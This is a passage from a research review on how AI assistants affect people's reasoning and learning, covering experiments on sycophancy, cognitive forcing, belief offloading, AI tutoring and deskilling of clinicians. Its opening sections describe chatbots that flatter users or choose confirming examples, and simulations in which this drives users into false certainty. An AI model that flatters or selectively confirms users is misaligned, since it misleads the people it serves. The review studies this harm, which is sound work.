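Batista and Griffiths show that flattery can mislead people who reason perfectly from what they see but don't know that the AI is flattering them. In their model, a person has some initial evidence, d₀, and tells an AI which hypothesis they favour. People voice each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so someone who is 30% sure of a claim voices it 30% of the time. An honest AI would reply with an example drawn from the world as it is. A flattering AI replies with an example, d₁, of the sort one would expect if the person were right. If the person treats this example as ordinary evidence, then for any hypothesis h, on average,

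E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the person's average belief in h after the conversation, and the right side is their belief before it. The person has learned nothing, because the example reflects what they already thought.

In the tenant's case, suppose each example points towards the hypothesis that generated it 80% of the time, and she starts out 30% confident that scuffs count as ordinary wear. With a flattering AI, there is a 38% chance that the example favours wear and raises her confidence to 63%, and a 62% chance that it favours damage and lowers her confidence to 10%. Her average confidence stays at 30% whether or not scuffs count as wear. With an honest AI, it would rise to 52% if they do and fall to 20% if they don't. Over a longer conversation in which she sticks to one opinion, the flattering AI's examples would keep supporting it, and she would become almost certain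 without having learned anything.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a well-known puzzle. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule. The rule was that all three are even. Over three rounds, people guessed the rule, said how sure they were and saw another example from an AI. Many people think of a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so people who see it can't tell from it that their guess is wrong.

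| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction, but told to praise the person | 11.8% | – |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary model behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Most people in every group failed to find the rule, so those whose confidence fell had usually become better calibrated. The harm came from examples that could not prove their guesses wrong. Praise does not seem to have been the main problem, since people who received it found the rule at least as often as those who used the ordinary model.

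The researchers did not preregister a prediction about the comparison between random examples and the ordinary model. One prediction they did preregister was that contradicting people would help them find the rule more often than confirming their guesses, but it received only weak support (p = 0.14). A number puzzle is also weak evidence about beliefs people care about, although the mechanism could apply to any topic on which an AI chooses what to show.

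Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The user begins undecided between a true and a false claim and gives an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The chatbot flatters the user in some share of its replies and is impartial in the rest. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

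This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened half the time with one that always flattered and could invent facts, and even flattery in one reply out of ten raised the rate. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Telling the user that the chatbot might flatter her also helped, but some risk remained. She was most vulnerable to moderate flattery, since constant flattery was easy to detect.

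The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title needs some qualification. The user who fares worst starts out falsely believing that her source is impartial. She has no other source and never sees decisive evidence, whereas real people can ask a friend or look something up. Still, in the model, bad beliefs can form without lazy thinking. Telling people to think harder will not help much if all their information comes from an assistant that agrees with them.

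### Advice on moral questions

Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so researchers can't count how often people followed bad advice on them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) instead studied which advice people want. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One used the person's values to argue for the choice those values favoured, one gave different reasons for that choice, and one used the person's values to argue for the opposite choice.

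People most often chose to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite choice (40% of selections, compared with about 30% for each of the others). This suggests that people don't only want an AI to agree with them, at least before they have committed themselves. They were also reluctant to hand over the decision. They chose no adviser in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted on a new task, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

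The researchers inferred which option people favoured from the questionnaire, so some participants may already have preferred the "opposite" choice. The experiment also measured which advisers people preferred, not whether the advice changed their judgment. Park and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI advice can influence moral judgments even when the AI is inconsistent. An adviser that picks a side at random gives no evidence about which side is right, so its recommendation alone should not change anyone's mind, though its arguments might if they include a point the person had overlooked.

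### Belief offloading

If people regularly let an AI settle such questions, they may hand over more than individual decisions. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define belief offloading as using something outside oneself to form, maintain or revise a belief. For an interaction with an AI to count, it must meet three conditions:

- Uptake: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI said or how it framed the matter.
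- Commitment: the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- Integration: the belief persists and keeps guiding what the person thinks and does.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with its customers, although their own values would have led them to the cheaper Aldi. By contrast, someone who asks the AI to compare prices and quality and then chooses a shop has delegated only the search.

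The three conditions are too broad to identify a harm, because a tenant who learns a correct rule from an AI, uses it in a letter and remembers it next year meets all of them. Guingrich and colleagues come closer to identifying a harm when they describe someone who endorses a claim primarily because the AI endorsed it. That person has no other grounds for the belief and may not notice when it stops being true.

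Belief offloading is a concept whose effects have not yet been measured. Guingrich and colleagues report no experiment and leave open the size and direction of those effects. The persuasion experiments show that AI can lead people to adopt new beliefs and that some of the change lasts for weeks. They do not show whether people hold a new belief because of the reasons given or because it came from an AI.

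### Telling deliberation from deference

The size of a shift in opinion does not by itself show how much people deliberated, so researchers need other measures of deliberation. Conspiracy believers changed their views substantially after reading detailed evidence, while people using biased autocomplete changed theirs without being persuaded by any explicit argument.

| Measure | Suggests deliberation | Suggests deference |
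|---|---|---|
| Response to good and bad arguments for the same conclusion | Good arguments move people further | Both move people equally |
| Response to the AI's stated reliability | People move roughly as far as Bayes' rule implies | People move equally far whatever the reliability |
| Explanation without the AI | People can give the reasons and answer an objection | People can repeat only the conclusion |
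| Checking, compared with a group without AI | People open as many sources or more | People open fewer |

The conspiracy experiments come closest to the first of these tests, with mixed results. People changed their beliefs nearly three times as much when the AI offered evidence as when it offered none, so they were not just accepting its verdict. But false evidence changed their beliefs about as much as true evidence did. They may have stopped checking because the AI sounded convincing, or they may have had no practical way to check during a short chat. Giving everyone a search engine alongside the assistant, and recording who used it and for which claims, would help distinguish these explanations.

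## Experiments that change how the answer is delivered

If people think less because a finished answer is in front of them, they should think more when it comes later, comes with questions, or doesn't come at all. Researchers have tried each of these changes. The cost-benefit account suggests that some should work, because copying is attractive only if it saves effort, and someone who has already worked out an answer has little effort left to save. But the changes can also make an assistant slower or less convenient, so people may not want to use it.

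### Committing, waiting or asking first

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' snap judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this approach, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it picked out the wrong ingredient to replace. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others first had to do one of three things:

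- commit to an answer of their own, which they could change later
- wait 30 seconds
- click a button to ask for the suggestion

| Group | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Found the right ingredient, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Comparison with the group that had no AI shows how much thinking the advice displaced. When the AI was wrong, people without it chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people shown its advice at once and 27% for the forced groups. Forcing recovered just under half of the correct answers that the advice had displaced. This is good evidence that timing matters, because the forced groups were offered the same suggestions and explanations. However, some people who had to press a button to see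 the AI's suggestions may never have pressed it, and so could not have followed the advice.

Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, which cancelled most of the gain from cases where the AI was wrong. The difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if forcing also led people to reject good advice. Based on these rough figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

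The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether it is better to have people commit, wait or ask. But waiting 30 seconds on each of 13 questions adds six and a half minutes, in a study that took people 15 minutes on average.

People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but chance could explain those differences. People resisted wrong advice best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is a clearer sign of a trade-off.

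Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. That warning is less convincing for the first half of the task, finding the right ingredient, where the groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Oddly, only the people who enjoy effortful thinking liked forcing significantly less than immediate advice.

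### Questions about an answer already on the screen

Forcing can also come after the answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task an AI supplied a plan and a finished draft, and in three of them the researchers had planted a mistake in the plan that carried through to the draft. The researchers had assigned each person to one of four groups, which differed in what people did after seeing the plan and the draft:

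- Assumptions: people said what the AI had taken for granted at one step of the plan.
- What-if: people picked the most important step and said what would happen if it changed or failed.
- Both: people answered the two questions in turn.
- Neither: people clicked "Proceed".

All participants then wrote feedback on the AI's work. Those who were asked about assumptions accepted fewer of the flawed drafts than those who were asked what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from participants who just clicked "Proceed". The study's conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore based on comparing two kinds of question, and it provides little evidence about whether asking a question is better than not asking one.

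A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, even suggested that the assumptions question made feedback less accurate than no question did. But it also showed people doing better on tasks with a planted mistake, when the raw results showed them doing worse. The outcome may have been coded backwards. If so, the adjusted analysis would support using the assumptions question, even over no question.

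Overall mental load was similar in all four groups, so the questions did not noticeably tire people. People who answered both questions rated them the most helpful but were not significantly better at catching mistakes.

These weaker results might mean that a question has less effect once people can see a complete draft, but the task and the measure also differed from those in the meal experiment. To test timing directly, researchers could ask some people the question before the draft appears and ask others the same question afterward.

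### Thinking first or adopting the answer

Both of those experiments measured what people did while they had the AI. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, tested whether the way people use it also affects how well they reason afterwards. They randomly assigned 900 adults to write an essay on a policy question, such as whether to ban private cars from city centres, in one of three ways:

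- Think first: the AI stayed locked until people had submitted their own position and a short outline. They then had to compare their points with the AI's, record at least one disagreement, and rewrite the text in their own words.
- Direct adoption: the instructions told people to let the AI write the arguments and to change as little as possible.
- No AI: people wrote the essay alone.

About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote an essay on another question without AI. Two raters who did not know the writers' groups scored the reasoning from 1 to 7. Among the 659 people in the main analysis, those who had adopted the AI's answer scored 0.38 points lower than those who had written alone. Those who had thought first scored 0.21 points higher than those who had written alone, but this difference was not significant after a correction for testing several outcomes, so the safer conclusion is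 that they did no worse.

Thinking first added only about a minute to the first essay, which took 14.2 minutes compared with 13.1 for direct adoption, though people also reported more effort. It also improved the essays they wrote with the AI, which scored 0.78 points higher for reasoning than those in the direct-adoption group. Even a user who cares only about the current essay might therefore accept the extra minute.

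In the fraction experiments described earlier, people chose whether to ask for hints or answers. Here people were assigned at random, so the result is better evidence that how people use an AI affects what they can do without it. It is weaker evidence about timing. The think-first group wrote an outline before seeing the AI's points, but it also compared, disagreed and rewrote. As Liu, Guo and colleagues point out, any of these steps could explain the difference. An experiment could isolate timing by keeping every step and letting half of the participants read the AI's points before writing their outline.

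Missed practice could also account for the gap. Unlike the direct-adoption group, the group without AI had just spent 13 minutes building an argument. Direct adoption was also an extreme case, because participants were told to copy. *Borrowed or kept?* describes it as a deliberate way of inducing dependence, not as a model of typical use.

The study was not preregistered, and the researchers removed 69 people from the group without AI because their essays looked machine-written, a judgment that is hard to check. The gap was still 0.38 with those people included, and 0.39 in an analysis of all 900 people that estimated the missing scores.

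### Assistants that decline to answer

An assistant can also leave the thinking to its user by declining to answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and several clearly worse ones. People chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds, but they never found out whether they were right.

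The AI gave one group advice on every decision and showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the first six. The researchers told this second group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but they chose the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from the person's own choice. The table shows how often people switched to it.

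| How people rated their own expertise | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI declined to give advice in some cases, people who rated themselves as experts became more willing to accept the advice it did give. Everyone else may have become less willing, but that decrease was not statistically significant in the main analysis. People's actual accuracy, unlike their self-rated expertise, did not predict how they responded.

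Self-rated experts seem to tire of constant advice. Among those whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, when it sometimes declined to give advice. These people also rated the mental burden of dealing with the advice lower when the AI sometimes declined (2.14 out of 5) than when it always advised (2.64). Other people's ratings were the same in both groups.

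Wolczynski and colleagues argue that this lighter burden explains why self-rated experts accepted more advice. But they estimate that it raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether people think harder when an AI declines to give advice. Everyone had to choose before seeing the AI's response, so they had already done their thinking when they learned they would get no advice. Accepting more advice was also harmless here because the advice was always good. If it had been wrong, accepting more of it could have led self-rated experts to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

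The film-trivia questions used by Marcoccia and colleagues would be a better test. Their participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they had an AI that was nearly always wrong. Researchers could give some participants an AI that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and see whether those participants become more willing to say it too.

### An AI that asks questions

The most radical change is to remove the answer altogether and have the AI ask questions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tried this with 1,173 Americans who were about to discuss a policy in groups of three. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid, the end of federal funding for public broadcasting, and police use of live facial recognition. Everyone read a neutral summary and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

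- AI questions: people talked to a chatbot that helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Its instructions told it to stay neutral, to keep replies to two or three sentences, and to suggest that people look up any facts they asked for.
- Written prompts: people wrote answers to three fixed questions on the same themes.
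- Video: people watched something unrelated.

The groups then discussed the policy in a text chat. An AI judge scored their messages on criteria including how well people justified their views, whether they respected counterarguments, and whether they sought common ground. Discussions after the AI's questions scored higher than those after the video (by 0.31 standard deviations) or the written prompts (by 0.27). About 62% of the groups prepared by the AI did better than the median group that had watched the video. The written prompts produced no detectable improvement over the video.

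The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. It may have come from a better understanding of the other side, since people who had talked to the AI reported slightly more empathy for opponents, and a better understanding of their reasons, than people who had used written prompts. Written prompts made people less sure that they understood the policy, but also slightly more extreme in their views than the video did. Perhaps people who reflect alone go over the arguments they already hold, while a chatbot can ask about the ones they have left out.

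The same model, Google's Gemma 4, both questioned the participants and judged the discussions, so its scores might be biased towards the style of argument that its own questions encouraged. Li and colleagues checked these scores against those of another Google model and against human ratings of 108 messages, and report good agreement. Human judges who did not know how each group had prepared could score all of the discussions to show whether the bias exists.

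### Reflection or influence

The AI's questions also changed people's opinions before the discussion began, though the AI never argued for a side. Everyone rated the policy on a seven-point scale at each stage.

| Change in opinion | AI questions | Written prompts | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average shift before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
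| Average shift over the whole session | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

More than one in six people changed their rating after an unrelated video, presumably because ratings vary from one time to the next or because people were still thinking about the summary. The AI's questions therefore account for about 13 of the 30 percentage points, only seven more than written prompts did.

Li and colleagues accept that such shifts could come from either reflection or steering. They argue against steering because people in all three groups had moved about equally far by the end. On their view, the AI's questions sped up changes that the discussion would have produced anyway.

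Equal distances are weak evidence, because people can move equally far for different reasons or towards different conclusions. The overall direction of change also did not differ between the groups, which is more reassuring. But that comparison was made after the discussion, which could have weakened any influence the AI had.

Neutrally worded questions can also influence people by directing their attention. A chatbot that asks a supporter of facial recognition about wrongful arrests, but never asks an opponent about unsolved crimes, favours one side without stating an opinion. In the biased autocomplete experiments, people likewise changed their views without reading an explicit argument. Researchers could measure this influence by comparing a chatbot that questions supporters' assumptions more closely with one that questions opponents' assumptions more closely. If people's views followed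 the slant of the questions, instructing the chatbot to stay neutral would not be enough, and someone would have to check its questions.

Even so, this is the clearest case so far of an AI adding to deliberation. The comparison with written prompts strengthens the evidence, since the people who got them had the same seven minutes and similar questions. The drawback is that people would have to spend seven minutes preparing for a discussion they might not otherwise prepare for.

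### Would people choose the slower tool?

Even if all of these results are correct, they may not matter outside an experiment, because participants had to use the version the researchers gave them, while other users can switch to an assistant that answers at once.

Students often seem to take the quicker route. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students who had to use an interactive AI-supported example rated it favourably, but few chose it when they could pick their own materials. One of the alternatives was a static example with the complete solution. This option was quicker and didn't involve AI, which suggests that students were drawn to the finished answer.

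People also tend to prefer help that is less useful to them. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compared a tutor that asked programming students guiding questions with one that improved the prompts they wrote for an AI. Students benefited when they used the questioning tutor, but they rated the prompt-improving tutor higher, even for learning. In one session, they pasted in 17 of the 35 prompts it suggested unchanged. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) found a similar mismatch among teachers who tried a questioning chatbot and one that gave long explanations. Only 39% gave the same answer when asked which they preferred and which had taught them more.

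Commercial assistants now offer the slower option too. In July 2025, OpenAI added an optional study mode to ChatGPT that, according to *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025), gives "step by step guidance instead of quick answers". Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) describes it as meant for students who want to use ChatGPT but don't want to cheat, though those students probably need it least. Anthropic and Google offer similar modes.

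No company appears to have published what share of its users turn these modes on, which is the figure the objection depends on. OpenAI has instead reported results. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) says that its research on tools such as study mode found "promising gains in student performance". Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that the gains appeared in microeconomics but not in neuroscience. Study mode may also have become harder to find. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026) relays a report by the academic Ethan Mollick that it had apparently disappeared from ChatGPT without an announcement, though typing "/study" or "/learn" still opened it.

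Turning on a learning mode does not guarantee that people will do the thinking. In informal tests for *TeachLM* (2025), ChatGPT's learning mode still gave away answers with little prompting. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) reports that students get around guiding questions by rephrasing their request or asking outright for the answer. They aren't always avoiding work, since a student who has been stuck for hours may have already done plenty of thinking and need only the missing step.

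Schools and employers could require the slower version, as the researchers did, and a one-minute delay before the AI unlocks would be easier to impose than a long series of questions. But they can't easily stop people from switching to another tool, and a tool that takes a lot of effort gives people a reason to switch. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), students sent the most messages to a programming assistant that replied with guiding questions and could not see their problem or code, and the fewest to one that gave direct guidance and could see both. Students would have less reason to switch from an assistant that could see their work and gave a direct answer once they had made a real attempt.

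## Field evidence from schools and clinics

Most laboratory experiments on AI and thinking last less than an hour, and participants have little at stake. Field studies follow students and professionals who use AI in their courses or jobs, then measure what they can do without it. Grades and patients' health give people stronger reasons to think for themselves. But researchers have less control over how people use the AI and what else changes during the study.

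### A mathematics trial in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran the best-known of these studies with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without AI. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways:

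- Books and notes: students worked without any device.
- Plain chatbot: students had GPT-4 in a window much like ChatGPT's, and it usually gave the solution when asked.
- Guarded tutor: students had the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also supplied it with the correct answers and common mistakes.

The table gives average scores out of 100. The score for each of the two AI groups is the average for students with books and notes plus that group's adjusted difference.

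| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Withholding the answer therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm, but it did not help students learn more than they would have from a textbook.

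Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so the students with the plain chatbot had a reason to try in the exam, but they still did worse. Low motivation is therefore a less likely explanation than in short experiments that pay a flat fee, and missed practice fits the result better. The grading may also have encouraged copying, because copied answers earned marks in the practice period.

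The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem, but Bastani and colleagues argue that its mistakes were not the main cause. They point out that its errors of logic lowered practice scores but had no significant effect on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its errors of logic did, although slips should have been easier to catch. This suggests that many students copied without reading closely.

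The chatbot's errors may still have caused some of the loss. On problems that it always got right, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 points, which chance could explain. Combining the estimates with how often the chatbot made each kind of error suggests that its mistakes caused roughly two of the five lost points, though this figure is very imprecise. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on school maths, which would reduce this source of harm but also give students less reason to check the answers.

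Students did not notice the loss. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better when they had not. In Contractor and Reyes's study, however, undergraduates learned more with AI, and those who had used it estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately. But if students generally expect AI to help, their estimates will tend to look accurate whenever it does.

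Students took the exam minutes after practicing, so the trial measured what they learned from one lesson, not whether they fell behind over the year.

### Less time studying, or less learned per hour

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports the trial mentioned earlier that tested students after 45 days. Barcaui gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. He randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT however they liked and the other half to use only search engines, libraries and course notes. In the surprise test, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right, compared with 68.5% for the other group.

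The ChatGPT group had also spent less time preparing, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Contractor and Reyes distinguish AI's effect on how long students study from its effect on how much they learn in a given time. They gave everyone the same 35 minutes and found a gain, whereas Barcaui's students could stop when they liked. When he adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5, so the difference in study time may account for about two-fifths of it. This adjustment is only a rough guide, because the students who chose to study longer probably differed in other ways too.

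The trial has other weaknesses:

- Thirty-five of the 120 students did not take the test, although similar numbers dropped out of each group.
- Barcaui did not check whether the group without ChatGPT avoided AI.
- There was no test straight after the talks. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with, not forgotten faster. Barcaui's curves showing faster forgetting simply assume that everyone started at 100%.
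- Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered the whole set. Many questions may have been about topics that students knew only from classmates' talks, and it is unclear why using ChatGPT for their own talk would affect those answers.

A study of ordinary homework also points to lost study time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot to get an answer to copy, with graph problems, which require them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If AI had changed how students work, time spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

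Over the next eleven quarters, relative time on word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school students, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On a college placement test that used the same kinds of problem, students also got faster on word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised. If they had simply become more efficient, they should have been faster in both settings.

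The evidence that they also learned less is weaker. On supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would have answered a question correctly before, about 53% would now. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

On unsupervised tests the same odds rose by 85%. The paper treats this reversal as strong evidence against explanations other than AI, but it mainly suggests that students used AI during the unsupervised tests. Something else could have lowered the supervised scores, such as weaker reading skills, and these test records begin only in mid-2020, during the pandemic. The records of study time and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, and neither shows who used AI. (Four of the five authors work for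 the company that owns ALEKS.)

### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

Some field trials have found large benefits. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes one with fewer than 200 undergraduates in an introductory physics course in autumn 2023. Using an AI tutor in their rooms, the students learned more than twice as much as in the usual class, and in less time. A World Bank programme in Nigeria also reported gains. Contractor and Reyes describe it as after-school English classes in which teachers guided students' use of Microsoft Copilot.

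The AI had a different role in each trial. At Harvard it replaced a class. In Turkey, every student had the same lesson from a teacher, and the chatbot took over the practice, when students are supposed to do the work themselves. In Nigeria, a teacher was there to steer students away from copying, and the sessions were in addition to the school day. Some of the gain there may have come from the extra teaching, unless the comparison group also had extra English lessons.

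| Study | What students used | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Chatbot that gave answers | Practice with books and notes | 5.4 points lower the same day |
| Bastani and colleagues | Tutor that gave only hints | Practice with books and notes | No detectable difference |
| Barcaui | ChatGPT, for as long as they liked | Study without AI, for as long as they liked | 11 points lower after about 45 days |
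| Contractor and Reyes | Any AI tool, for up to 35 minutes | The same time without AI | 7.2 points higher at once, 3.9 after a week |
| KQED (Harvard trial) | AI tutor in their dorm | The usual class | More than twice as much learned |

The type of test also matters. The Turkish exam asked students to solve problems like the ones they had just practised, so anyone who had copied the answers had skipped the best preparation for it. Contractor and Reyes tested facts and concepts from an unfamiliar topic, which a student can pick up from a good explanation. A chatbot might help students on a test of facts and concepts but hurt them on a test of problem solving, even if they use it in the same way.

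A ban on giving answers doesn't explain all the results either. Students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment could ask for anything and still gained, while students who used the guarded tutor in Turkey, which refused to give answers, gained nothing. It seems more likely that AI harms learning when it replaces work that the test depends on, and helps when it replaces something less useful, such as a lecture that a student cannot interrupt.

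### Colonoscopies without AI

Professionals already have the skills that students are trying to acquire, but they risk losing them. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some clinics use software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Doctors judge examination quality partly by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

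A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* examined whether doctors who had become used to this software found fewer adenomas without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and 648 without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined.

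Nobody randomly assigned these doctors to use AI, so the fall could have other causes. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors and still found lower odds of detection (an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no change), but they could adjust only for recorded differences. If the doctors did more colonoscopies in total once they had AI, they may have hurried the ones without it. Detection may also have changed with the season or a general trend, which a comparison group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to rule out.

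A Norwegian trial that followed doctors for longer found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

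| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last period with the first was 0.93, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in this group. But the Norwegian trial did not count smaller polyps, and doctors could have become worse at finding those.

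Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If doctors scan the screen less widely while they are used to having the software, that habit may fade after they stop using it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel less when the software is on, which fits this idea.

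A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software enough to lose any skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but their last period came an average of about 17 months after their first. They should have improved in that time with or without AI, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in colonoscopies done without AI.

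The Polish result is therefore a warning that no one has yet confirmed. It also concerns a narrow kind of thinking. A doctor who misses a growth because no box appeared on the screen has made an error of omission, but the error is a lapse of attention rather than a failure to weigh reasons for and against a diagnosis.

### Lawyers and support agents

Evidence from other professions is sparse but more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which, after working with an AI drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers did better without AI but junior lawyers did not. They also cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents showed signs of learning from the AI that assisted them.

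The result for lawyers fits the view that offloading is safer for people who have already mastered a skill. A senior lawyer can see why the assistant's wording is better than her own and use it next time, but a junior lawyer may not be able to tell. But the Polish doctors were also experts, and they appeared to get worse. One difference is that the lawyer can learn from a draft as a worked example, while the doctor sees a box on a screen marking where to look and learns little about how to search.

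### Meta-analyses of ChatGPT and learning

These mixed results contrast with headlines about large benefits from ChatGPT, many of which came from a 2025 meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan. It pooled the results of 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations and "higher-order thinking" by 0.457. The first effect would put the average student with ChatGPT ahead of about 81% of students without it. Readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026).

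The journal retracted it in April 2026. The *Retraction Note* cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" and says that Wang and Fan did not respond to correspondence about the retraction. One critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, had found many mistakes in the figures they took from other studies. Another, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results more readily than null ones. It found that the evidence for all the claimed benefits, including the benefit to higher-order thinking, disappeared after the correction.

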